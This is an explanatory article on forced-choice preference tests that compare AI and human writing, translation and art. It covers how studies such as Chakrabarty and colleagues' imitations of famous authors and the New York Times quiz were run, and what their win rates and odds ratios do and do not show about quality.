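# Forced-choice preference tests of AI and human creative work

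## What is a forced-choice preference test, and how is one run?

A forced-choice preference test measures which of two things people like better. A researcher shows a judge two works and asks which one the judge prefers. The judge must pick one, and cannot call the works equal or reject both. Psychologists have used such comparisons since the 1920s, and market researchers use them on products. Researchers now also use them to compare AI with people, by pairing a piece of AI writing, art or music with a human piece and measuring how often judges choose the AI one. That share is called the win rate, and many claims that AI now writes as well as people are based on it.

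Most of the work in such a test happens before any judge reads a line.

### Preparing the works

For example, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran one of the larger tests on literary prose. They first hired 28 writers, nearly all from American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which grant the country's highest degree in creative writing. Each writer picked well-known authors from a list of 50 and imitated them in excerpts of up to 450 words, for $75 an excerpt. Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 human excerpts.

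In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) give a reason for not using passages by the famous authors themselves. A judge could find the original with a web search, or might remember it, and would then lean towards it. Other researchers do use published work. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 pieces from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, used the published English translations of 15 novels. They chose recent ones to lower the risk that the AI models had been trained on them.

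The AI works should answer the same brief as the human ones. Chakrabarty's writers received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a real passage by that author. For the novelist Ottessa Moshfegh, the summary described a narrator who buys a video recorder to tape the news on September 11 and keeps rewatching the footage. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the identical brief. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The briefs were then no longer quite equal, since the human writers had only the 20 excerpts and whatever they had read on their own.

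Researchers also have to decide what to do with bad AI output. When a fine-tuned model's excerpt copied the original or left out part of the content, Chakrabarty and colleagues generated a new one. They used GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward phrasing in the rest. Haverals and Martin removed only stray remarks such as "Here is the rewritten version". There seems to be no settled practice. As researchers discard and repair more output, the test increasingly measures the combined work of the model and its editors.

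The two texts should also be similar in length. If one is twice as long as the other, a judge may reward the extra detail or resent the extra reading, and researchers cannot separate either reaction from a view of the writing in the final count. Chakrabarty and Dhillon required excerpts to match the length of the original passage, between 200 and 450 words. Translations of the same text are usually close in length already. In Ferstler and colleagues' test, the human versions averaged 7,623 words and the machine versions 7,676.

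Then the researchers hide who wrote what. Haverals and Martin measured how much this matters by showing 556 people the same texts under different labels and asking which passage better fitted a named style. Without labels, people chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with true labels and rose to 61.5% when the labels were swapped, so that the AI text carried Queneau's name. Changing the labels alone shifted the result by almost 14 percentage points, more than the gap many tests are designed to detect.

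Removing names may not be enough to hide who or what wrote a text, because typography can reveal it. Ferstler and colleagues therefore standardized quotation marks, apostrophes and ellipses in both versions. Tests also differ in how much they conceal. In Haverals and Martin's unlabelled group, nothing on the screen mentioned AI. Ferstler's readers knew that a machine had produced one of the two translations, but not which one, and readers who know this will probably try to guess.

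### Putting the question

Some people favour whichever work is on the left, or whichever they read first. If the AI work were always on the left, that habit would look like a preference for AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues randomised the order of the pairs and the left-right placement on every trial. Readers can't read two 30-page excerpts side by side, so Ferstler and colleagues balanced the reading order instead. For each book, one reader started with the human translation and another started with the machine translation.

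The wording of the question determines what the test measures. Chakrabarty's readers answered "Which response is better in terms of writing quality?" and were reminded to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. In a separate task, they also saw the famous author's own passage and chose the imitation closer to it in voice and style. The two questions sometimes gave different results. When the models were given only the brief, general readers showed no clear preference on style but chose the AI excerpt more often on quality.

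Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025), in *UI-Bench*, compared websites made by ten AI tools, with no human-made sites in the test. They asked 194 designers, developers and other professionals, "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" They chose this over "Which one do you like more?" because they wanted judgments based on professional standards, and the second question might draw out personal taste. Ferstler's readers said which translation they would rather keep reading. A correct but dull work could win on the client question and lose on the reading question.

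The judge then picks, and Chakrabarty's readers also had to justify each choice in two or three sentences with evidence from the text. These reasons helped the researchers spot people clicking at random, and they excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the reasons. The 28 MFA writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The researchers also recruited 516 general readers with college degrees through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgements.

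### Counting the choices

Suppose five judges each read the same 20 pairs of short stories, with one story in each pair by a person and one by a model. Each judge chooses one story from every pair, which makes 100 judgements. If the judges choose the model's story 54 times, the model's win rate is 54%.

A result of 54 out of 100 is weak evidence of any preference, because 100 coin tosses give between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time. The uncertainty is even larger when five people give 20 opinions each, because their answers provide less information than one opinion from each of 100 people. Chakrabarty and colleagues allow for this by treating each reader's judgements as a cluster in their statistics.

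The result also depends on whether researchers count votes or pairs. Suppose that every pair in the example split three votes to two, with 14 pairs favouring the AI story and 6 the human one. The AI stories then have 14 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 54 of the 100 votes, as before. But a researcher who counts the pairs in which a majority chose the AI story will report that AI won 14 out of 20, or 70%. A similar difference in counting probably explains a small discrepancy between the two papers on the MFA writers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who used the majority verdict of three experts, report a 62% preference for the fine-tuned AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who analysed single judgements, report a figure of 58% for the experts on writing quality.

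Some of these papers also report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The toy result's odds of 54 to 46 come to 1.17. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the AI work by the odds of choosing the human work, which squares the number, so the toy result would appear as 1.38. Their odds ratio of 1.87 for expert judgements of quality corresponds to the 58% win rate just mentioned, not to a lead of nearly two to one.

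### Preferring a work and spotting the machine

An identification test uses the same pairs but asks which work a machine made. The two tests are similar enough that people confuse their results. A score of 50% on an identification test means that judges could not tell the machine's work from the human's, while in a preference test it means that they chose each equally often, which can happen even when every judge knows which work is which.

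Ferstler and colleagues asked readers both questions. After reading two full versions of an excerpt, readers identified the machine translation in 17 of 30 comparisons, about what they would get by guessing. When the same readers later compared short passages from the same books side by side, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases. So people can prefer one version without being able to tell which is human and which is machine. People can also prefer AI work that they find less human-like. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared AI answers with real ones from question-and-answer sites such as Quora and Reddit. Judges found the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. The study used forum answers rather than literature, and judges saw both questions on one screen, so one judgement may have influenced the other,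 as the researchers acknowledge.

The two judgements are related. In 28 of Ferstler's 30 comparisons, readers believed that the translation they preferred was the human one. The data don't show which judgement influenced the other.

### One pair, five ways to answer

Forced choice is one of the response formats in use. For example, a judge might read two openings of a story about a woman clearing out her late father's workshop, opening A written by a person and opening B by a model. If the judge finds both competent and leans very slightly towards A, how that opinion is recorded depends on the format.

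| Format | What the judge does | This judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks A or B | A |
| Choice with a tie option | Picks A, B or "no preference" | No preference |
| Graded comparison | Picks the better one and says by how much | A, slightly |
| Absolute rating | Gives each opening a score from 1 to 7 | A: 5, B: 5 |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and the worst of four openings, A, B, C and D | Best: C, worst: D |

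Best-worst scaling needs the two extra openings because with only A and B it would be the same as a forced choice. Four openings form six pairs, and picking C as best and D as worst settles five of them: C beats the other three, and A and B both beat D. The choice between A and B remains open.

A graded comparison may or may not allow ties. When Ferstler and colleagues asked readers which translation they would continue with, they offered four answers, two for each side and none for a tie. Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons (16 clearly) and the machine translation in 11 (7 clearly). The narrower question of which version handled dialogue better did allow a tie, and readers chose the human version 17 times, the machine version 9 times and a tie 4 times.

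Absolute ratings also come in two kinds, depending on what the judge can see. In separate judgement, the judge scores each work alone, as Ferstler's readers did when they rated the first translation from 1 to 5 before opening the second. In side-by-side judgement, the judge sees both works and can compare them even when giving each an absolute score. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), which compares AI texts with other AI texts, describes side-by-side ratings. Three reviewers saw both texts in a pair and scored each from 1 to 5 on five aspects of the writing. For another 30 pairs, a single reviewer per pair made a graded comparison on a five-level scale.

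### From choices to a scale

Researchers use forced choices partly because comparisons can measure how highly people regard different works, even though each choice collects less information than a rating. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed in 1927 how this kind of measurement works. The more evenly judges split between two works, the closer the two probably are in people's estimation. Researchers can use these proportions to place works on a scale without asking any judge for a number.

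The other part is convenience. Someone who would struggle to rank 30 wines, or to score them consistently over an evening, can usually say which of two glasses tastes better. Jung and colleagues avoided ratings because designers interpret a scale differently from one another and reference points influence their scores. They also cite work on school assessment in which rankings built from comparisons reached reliabilities of about 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. They did not collect ratings, so their test does not show that comparing worked better. The reliability figures also describe whole rankings built from many judgements, and people often disagree about a single pair. Ferstler's two readers per book preferred the same translation of the full excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books.

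The usual way to turn choices into a scale today is the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. As Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, points out, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had introduced the same model in 1929. It gives every competitor a positive number, its strength. If X has strength x and Y has strength y, then

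P(X beats Y) = x / (x + y)

If a human-written story has strength 1 and a story by model X beats it in 60% of comparisons, X's story has strength 1.5, because 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. If a story by model Y beats the human story in 75% of comparisons, its strength is 3, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Nobody has compared the two AI stories with each other, but the formula predicts that Y's will beat X's in 3 / (3 + 1.5), or about 67%, of comparisons. The formula is useful when there are many competitors and judges have compared only some of the possible pairs. With only two competitors, it just restates the win rate.

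The model's predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths. Strengths of 10, 15 and 30 would give the same predictions as 1, 1.5 and 3, so a high strength does not by itself mean that a story is good. The basic model also assumes that every comparison has a winner, which suits forced choice, although Newman describes an extension that handles ties.

Developers use the same kind of judgement to train language models. People choose between two of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. It ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry scale to the votes. Jung and colleagues cite a total of more than 240,000 votes.

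## What have blind comparisons of AI and human creative work found?

In most blind tests, general readers have chosen AI writing slightly more often than human writing. Readers with training in creative writing preferred the human work in the one large test that recruited them, but they preferred the AI work when researchers trained a model on the books of the author it was imitating. Almost all of these tests used passages of a page or two at most, and the few tests of longer texts have had conflicting results.

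### Imitations of famous authors

The most detailed evidence on literary prose comes from imitations that Chakrabarty and colleagues collected of 50 authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux and the Booker Prize winners Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The researchers had copyright law in mind. When American courts decide whether someone may copy a book without permission, they consider whether the copying harms the market for that book. AI imitations could do so if readers like them as much as human writing.

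The three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them with stronger ones. The results, especially those for prompted models, are therefore weak evidence of what AI can do now.

Each prompted model wrote 50 excerpts from the writers' brief alone, and the researchers paired each one with a human excerpt in the style of the same author. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o wrote the AI excerpts for another 90 pairs. Three MFA writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question. This table gives the AI's win rate in each condition and a measure of the judges' agreement.

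| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Kappa | Fine-tuned AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, writing quality | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| MFA writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 0.58 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |

The win rates for the fine-tuned models are the researchers' own estimates. For the prompted models, they report odds ratios of 0.13, 0.16, 1.82 and 1.06, from top to bottom, which correspond roughly to the percentages shown. Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

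When the AI excerpts came from prompted models, MFA writers chose the human excerpt nearly three-quarters of the time on both questions, while general readers chose the AI excerpt in 50% to 62% of quality comparisons, depending on the model.

Fine-tuning shifted both groups' preferences towards the AI writing, much more on style than on quality. One would expect this, since training on an author's complete works directly teaches the model how that author writes. The 58% for quality among MFA writers is the least certain of the four fine-tuned results. It is based on 270 judgements, with a reported margin of error that runs from about 52% to 63%.

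The result also comes from only 30 AI texts. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, and the researchers paired it with each of the three human imitations of the same author, making 90 pairs. An unusually good or bad AI excerpt therefore counts three times.

The AI excerpt won more than half of the quality judgements for 28 of the 30 authors, with a median win rate of 67%, and its lead was statistically clear for 21 of them. A few excerpts that happened to do well could not have produced this pattern. But these figures pool all readers, and general readers made 63 of the 72 quality judgements for each author, so the results mostly reflect general readers' preferences.

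Compared with the prompted models, fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate on quality for 24 of the 30 authors. The change ranged from a fall of 14 percentage points to a gain of 46. The amount of text an author had published made almost no difference.

Based on the kappa figures, two general readers given the same prompted pair would have chosen the same excerpt as better written only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 57% win rate was therefore a slight overall preference among readers who often disagreed. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the variety of people's tastes. Careless reading could also produce such low agreement, although the researchers did screen for it.

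The MFA writers' 58% preference for fine-tuned AI arose differently. For kappa to reach 0.67, all three experts must have picked the same excerpt in roughly three out of four pairs. In most pairs, then, they agreed on which excerpt was better and chose the AI one somewhat more often than the human one, rather than leaning slightly towards AI across 90 near-ties.

One of these pairs imitates the novelist Marilynne Robinson. In the human version, a narrator wonders how craving something differs from fulfilment, then describes a friend who drops a berry into her mouth. The fine-tuned model's version opens, "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." Chakrabarty and Dhillon print comments from an expert and a general reader who both preferred the AI text. The expert admired the rhythm of a long sentence about evening falling, and the general reader singled out the image of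 a berry in the wild.

Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs that software uses to recognise AI text. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The MFA writers had tended to reject the prompted excerpts that Pangram scored as most machine-like, while general readers were much less sensitive to the features it detected.

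### The follow-up with the same writers

In January 2026, Chakrabarty and Dhillon published a second analysis. It uses the same 28 writers, 50 authors and numbers of pairs, so it does not independently confirm the first. This time, five readers from a panel of 131 general readers judged each pair, and the analysis counts majority verdicts instead of single judgements.

| Readers and question | Pairs won by prompted AI | Pairs won by fine-tuned AI |
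|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, writing quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| MFA writers, style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| General readers, writing quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| General readers, style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The MFA writers seem to judge the quality of prompted AI more harshly here, favoring it 17% of the time, compared with 27% in the first analysis. Most of that gap probably comes from counting the majority vote of three experts instead of each expert's choice. If experts independently choose the human excerpt 73% of the time, a majority of three will choose it about 82% of the time.

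Chakrabarty and Dhillon's summary that the general readers consistently preferred AI writing is true only of the fine-tuned models. Excerpts from the prompted models won 84 of 150 pairs on quality and 71 of 150 on style, and both counts are close enough to 75 that they could be due to chance.

The two papers also differ on whether general readers liked the fine-tuned excerpts more than the MFA writers did. The first analysis found a clear difference on quality (70% against 58%), while the follow-up found no significant difference. The first deserves more weight on this point because it had 2,160 separate judgements. The follow-up compared 62 AI wins out of 90 with 56 out of 90, and a sample of that size could easily miss a real difference.

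The follow-up included interviews with 21 of the writers, who learned a few weeks after the judging ended who had written what. Each received 15 pairs to review, ten in which another judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own and five in which the writer had preferred an AI excerpt to a colleague's. One said they were "pretty horrified". Another worried that they had looked mainly for readability and picked the easier text over the more unusual one. Because the writers had just learned the answers, their comments may not describe what they were thinking when they chose. The comments do show that some experts, on reflection, did not think their choices reliably reflected what they value.

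### The New York Times quiz

The best-known result comes from *Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?*, an interactive quiz by journalists Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson that the New York Times published on 9 March 2026. Readers saw five pairs of short passages and picked one from each. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who consulted the page on 12 March, report that more than 86,000 readers took part and that 54% preferred the AI text.

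The AI passages came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the company has since released stronger models. According to the quiz's introduction, quoted by the blogger mleddy in *AI or Humans?* (2026), the journalists asked AI to pick an existing piece of strong writing and then write its own version in its own voice, so Claude also helped choose the human passages. All five came from admired works, but mleddy thought that not all of them were especially good.

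The forum post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reproduces the passages and gives the share of readers who chose each one, as it stood some weeks after publication.

| Category | Human passage | Subject of Claude's passage | Readers choosing Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction | Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | A church with no roof | 50% |
| Fantasy | Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | The hidden cost of magical healing | 49% |
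| Science writing | Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | Human bodies made from the matter of stars | 65% |
| Historical fiction | Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | A man whose letters have several meanings | 44% |
| Poetry | Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | The burial of an owl | 48% |

The quiz had fewer controls than the academic tests. Chakrabarty's writers and models described the same events, whereas a quiz reader might choose a passage about an owl over one about a fish because they prefer the subject. Claude's passages were also longer in all five pairs (58 to 74 words, against 50 to 67 for the human ones). The human passages were famous, and mleddy expected any reader of modern American poetry to recognise Bishop's poem at once. A reader who recognises it is no longer judging blind.

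#### What the 54% counts

The five shares in the forum post average 51% for Claude, not the reported 54%. Timing explains part of the difference, because the quiz kept counting as more people took it. On 10 March, the day after publication, the blog post *I might not be human, after all* (2026) recorded shares for AI of 66%, 54%, 69%, 51% and 48%, an average of almost 58%. The 54% dates from two days later and the 51% from some weeks after that. If all three figures are shares of choices, AI's share fell steadily.

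But the 54% may instead be the share of readers who chose Claude in at least three of the five pairs. Commenters on *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* quote the quiz as telling each reader at the end which kind of writing they had preferred. Every reader would have had a majority for one kind, because there were five pairs and no way to skip one. Claude's lead in individual choices would then be smaller. If readers picked Claude's passage 52% of the time, and their choices in different pairs were unrelated, about 54% of them would have a majority for Claude.

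Both readings fit the figures. In individual choices on 12 March, Claude led by 54 to 46 on the first reading and by about 52 to 48 on the second. In the later figures, its lead almost disappears on either reading, and it is ahead in only one of the five pairs.

Nobody has established why the numbers fell. The quiz was open to anyone, so people who took it in the first hours may have had different tastes from those who took it later. Some later visitors had probably also seen the passages discussed online.

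#### How much the quiz can show

With a sample of 86,000, random variation in who took the quiz would move the result for these five pairs by only about a third of a percentage point. But five pairs are very few, and Claude's share of the vote ranged from 44% to 65% across them. If they are treated as a sample of all the pairs Claude might have put together in this way, its average could plausibly lie anywhere from 41% to 61%. Without the Sagan passage, Claude's average in the later figures drops to 48%, which puts the human writers ahead.

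The quiz also recorded choices from people who liked neither passage, and its count does not distinguish these from choices by people who liked the passage they picked. One blogger picked Claude's text all five times but found both the human and AI passages artificial and pretentious (*I might not be human, after all*).

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the quiz as independent support for their findings. Its results match one of them, general readers' modest preference for prompted AI on writing quality. The quiz did not test the larger effect of fine-tuning, because Claude had no special training on the authors included, and it cannot confirm how expert readers choose, because it did not separate their answers from everyone else's.

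Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, calls the quiz a deeply defective experiment whose results people have wildly over-interpreted, but accepts the general direction of its results. Read regards it as well established that people in blind comparisons consistently, if modestly, prefer AI text, and discusses a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which this held for poetry.

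### Longer works

In *a simple question about ai and art*, Mauk asks why nearly all attempts to show that AI can produce literature use short excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues say they chose short excerpts because these isolate the voice and style that a writer has to sustain in any longer work, and because the models of the time could not maintain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words. Their results therefore cover only a part of writing that the models could already do.

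The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence organised a test with complete short stories. He and three other established authors each wrote one on the same subject, and ChatGPT 5 produced four more. This avoids two weaknesses of the studies of excerpts, because the authors wrote as themselves instead of imitating someone, and no reader could have recognised the stories, which were new. According to the blog post *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, three out of four readers preferred AI.

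That figure needs caution because it comes from an AI enthusiast's account of someone else's experiment. Eight stories are also too few to represent AI and human fiction in general, a weakness the test shares with the newspaper quiz. One very good or very bad story could account for much of the result.

Readers have also preferred human work in comparisons of long texts, as in the translation study by Ferstler and colleagues. Readers in that study chose the human version slightly more often in short passages (68% of the time) than in long excerpts (63%), which suggests that the preference did not arise because readers tire of machine prose over many pages. Because the novelist had already supplied the plot and characters, the study cannot show whether a model could invent a long story that readers would choose over a human one.

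### Images

The evidence on images is thinner, but it agrees with the newspaper quiz. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander tested online whether people could tell AI images from human art. Hanania reports in *Can AI Replace Me Already?* that participants were right 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and that they generally preferred the AI images.

People leaned towards the AI pictures even though they could recognise them somewhat more often than chance. But participants looking for signs of AI may not look at a picture as they would in a gallery, which could change their preferences. Read argued at the time that the test had not really proved a preference for AI art, but thought that most people probably do have one.

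### The main results side by side

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so a higher figure in one row does not mean that the AI work in that row was better.

| Art form and source | Human baseline | Judges | Response format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary excerpts, prompted AI (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | MFA writers imitating 50 authors | 28 MFA writers, 516 general readers | Forced choice on writing quality | AI win rate 27% (MFA writers), 57% (general readers) |
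| Literary excerpts, fine-tuned AI (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | MFA writers imitating 30 authors | The same two groups | Forced choice on writing quality | AI win rate 58% (MFA writers), 70% (general readers) |
| Five short passages (New York Times quiz) | Published passages that Claude selected | More than 86,000 self-selected readers | Forced choice on liking | 54% for AI on 12 March 2026, average of 51% some weeks later |
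| Style exercises (Haverals and Martin) | Published translation of Queneau | Part of a group of 556 people | Choice of the passage that better fits a named style | AI win rate 55% without labels |
| Long excerpts from 15 translated novels (Ferstler and colleagues) | Published translations | Two readers per book | Graded comparison without a tie option | Human version preferred in 19 of 30 comparisons |
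| Short stories (Lawrence's test, as told in *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*) | Four established authors | Members of the public | Blind reading of eight stories | Three out of four readers reportedly preferred AI |
| Images (Alexander's test, as told by Hanania) | Human art | Online participants | Identification, with preferences also recorded | AI images generally preferred |

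## What does a win rate say about quality?

People who quote a win rate usually want to know how much better or worse the AI work is, which a win rate doesn't measure directly. Researchers can estimate this from a win rate with a statistical model, but only by making assumptions that often don't hold for creative work. When the assumptions are wrong, AI work can win most comparisons even though it is worse on average.

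### From a win rate to a gap in quality

The oldest model linking win rates to quality comes from Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Each time a judge reads a story, the judge forms an impression of how good it is. Another judge may like the story more, and the same judge may like it less when tired. Thurstone treated these impressions as points on a line, scattered around an average. The average is the story's latent quality, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, measures the scatter. When two stories compete, the judge picks the one that makes the better impression at that moment.

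Suppose that the impressions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that the impression of one story has no effect on the impression of the other. Then

win rate = Φ((μA − μH) / √(σA² + σH²))

A stands for the AI work and H for the human work. Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so Φ(0) is 0.5. The top of the fraction is the gap in latent quality. The bottom combines the scatter in both impressions, because a lucky or unlucky reading of either story can change the choice.

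The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the gap from a win rate. Researchers rarely know the two values of σ, so the simplest version of the model sets both to 1. For a win rate of 58%, the point on a standard bell curve with 58% of the area below it is 0.202. Multiplying that by √2 gives a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations.

| Win rate | Gap in latent quality, in standard deviations |
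|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 54% | 0.14 |
| 58% | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 1.19 |
| 90% | 1.81 |
| 99% | 3.29 |

A gap of 0.29 is small. If the AI story leads by that much, about 61% of its readings will leave a better impression than the human story's average, compared with 50% if the two were equal. With a gap of 1.19, the figure is 88%.

The gaps in this table are measured in units of the judges' own inconsistency and disagreement. If one story is a full point better than another and impressions of each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the better story wins 76% of the time. If the standard deviation is 3 points, it wins only 59% of the time. The gaps for two groups of readers therefore don't belong on a common scale. The general readers' 70% for fine-tuned AI converts to 0.74 and the MFA writers' 58% to 0.29, but each gap is measured in that group's own standard deviations.

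### Getting a win rate out of an odds ratio

The odds ratios in Chakrabarty and colleagues' paper are the squares of the ordinary odds, so anyone converting the results has to extract the win rates first. For MFA writers judging fine-tuned AI on style, the ratio is 8.16, which corresponds to a win rate of 74%. Reading it as ordinary odds would give 89%.

The squaring comes from the way the researchers set up their regression. They enter every judgement as two rows, one for each excerpt, and record in each row whether the reader chose that excerpt. For the MFA writers and the fine-tuned excerpts, the model reduces to

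log-odds of being chosen = α + β × (1 for an AI excerpt, 0 for a human one)

and the reported odds ratio is e^β. Every judgement has exactly one winner. So if readers choose a share p of the AI excerpts, they choose a share 1 − p of the human ones. The log-odds are then log(p / (1 − p)) for AI excerpts and the same number with a minus sign for human excerpts. β is the distance between the two, which is twice log(p / (1 − p)), and therefore

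odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The published coefficients fit this exactly. For style, α is −1.050 and β is 2.100, twice the size with the opposite sign. The log-odds for AI excerpts are −1.050 + 2.100 = 1.050, or odds of 2.86 to 1, which is a win rate of 74%. The win rate can also be calculated directly from the odds ratio (OR) as √OR / (1 + √OR). For an odds ratio of 1.87, the square root is 1.37, so the win rate is 1.37 / 2.37, or 58%.

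| Readers and question (fine-tuned AI) | Reported odds ratio | Win rate if read as ordinary odds | Actual win rate | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, style | 8.16 | 89% | 74% | 0.91 |
| MFA writers, writing quality | 1.87 | 65% | 58% | 0.29 |
| General readers, style | 16.65 | 94% | 80% | 1.19 |
| General readers, writing quality | 5.42 | 84% | 70% | 0.74 |

The predicted probabilities in the paper's supplement match the actual win rates. The squaring doesn't affect the significance tests either, since it doubles both the coefficient and its standard error. But the wording is easy to misread. The supplement calls 8.16 an 8-fold preference for AI, and the main text describes six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing over prompted AI. The MFA writers actually chose the human excerpts about two and a half times as often as the prompted ones.

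The regression averages the log-odds of the three prompted models, so the squaring is approximate for them, but the error is small. The odds ratio of 0.13 for MFA writers on quality gives a win rate of 26.7%, while the plain average of the three models' win rates is 27.3%.

The bigger risk is in comparing papers. A researcher who enters each judgement once would report odds of 1.37 for the same 58%, and a reader comparing that with 1.87 would wrongly conclude that the preferences differ.

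### What the conversion takes for granted

Setting both values of σ to 1 assumes that judges are equally unsure about every work. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone thought this assumption reasonable for metal weights that all look alike, but unlikely to hold for English compositions. When it fails, equal win rates can correspond to unequal gaps in quality. In an example from that paper, specimens A, B and C have scatters of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. B's latent quality is 1 point above A's, and C's is 1.5 points above B's, but B beats A in 71% of comparisons and C beats B in 71% too.

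This matters for literature because some writing divides readers. Suppose a plain human story and an experimental one are both 1 point better than an AI story. If readers' impressions of the plain story and the AI story each have a scatter of 0.5, the plain story wins 92% of the time. If impressions of the experimental story have a scatter of 1.5, it wins only 74% of the time. The win rate therefore understates how much better or worse a divisive work is than the work it is compared with.

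The conversion also assumes that the two impressions are independent. Thurstone thought they might not be, because a judge in a generous mood may think better of both works, or a very good work may make the one beside it look worse. The full version of the law accounts for this with a correlation term, r, which changes the bottom of the fraction to √(σA² + σH² − 2rσAσH). A win rate of 58% then means a gap of 0.20 if r is 0.5, and 0.35 if r is −0.5, instead of 0.29. Thurstone expected r to be near zero for complex things such as handwriting and children's drawings, but researchers cannot check this with a test that asks for one choice per pair.

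Pooling is probably the most serious problem. The law originally described one observer comparing the same two things many times. Thurstone extended it to a group in which each person compares them once. A preference test of AI writing goes further by pooling choices across dozens of different pairs, as if they were all repeats of one comparison.

An overall win rate can hide large differences within pairs. The MFA writers chose the AI excerpt on quality 58% of the time, but they mostly agreed on which excerpt in each pair was better, so the result did not come from near-ties. If every pair had been equally one-sided, their kappa of 0.67 would mean that the favoured excerpt received about 91% of the votes in each pair, a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations. The AI excerpt would have been the favourite in about 60% of pairs, and large differences in both directions would have mostly cancelled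 out in the total.

Results also vary so widely between authors that a single win rate for AI imitating a famous author describes few cases well. With all readers pooled, fine-tuned AI's win rate on quality runs from 49% for imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 92% for Cheryl Strayed. On style, it runs from 18% for Tony Tulathimutte to 98% for Roxane Gay.

### Many small wins and a few large losses

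AI can win most comparisons and still write worse stories on average. In ten pairs of stories whose quality could be scored exactly, the AI story might be better by 1 point in seven pairs and the human story better by 5 points in the other three. AI would win 70% of the comparisons, but its total lead would be 7 × 1 − 3 × 5 = −8 points, an average of −0.8 points per pair. Thurstone's formula would convert the 70% into a lead for AI of 0.74 standard deviations, which has the wrong sign.

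The formula goes wrong because it assumes a symmetrical bell curve, in which the average and the median are the same. If judges make no errors, a win rate above 50% means only that the median difference in quality favours AI. When the differences are lopsided, the average can favour human work. This would happen if models wrote steadily competent prose while people usually wrote something slightly weaker and occasionally something far better. Forced choices cannot show whether this happens.

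Which figure matters depends on what the writing is for. A shop that needs a hundred product descriptions may care mostly about how often the AI version is better, while a publisher looking for one remarkable novel cares about the three pairs with the large gaps.

Recruiting more judges doesn't solve the problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies it in language model training, where developers also learn what people value from pairwise choices. If people always pick the option they like more, a choice doesn't show whether they like it much more or are just breaking a tie. Some inconsistency helps, because a person who wavers will pick the better option more reliably when the gap is large. Many repeated choices by one person would therefore reveal the gap. But the paper proves that no method can always recover the average gap from a single choice by each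 of many people.

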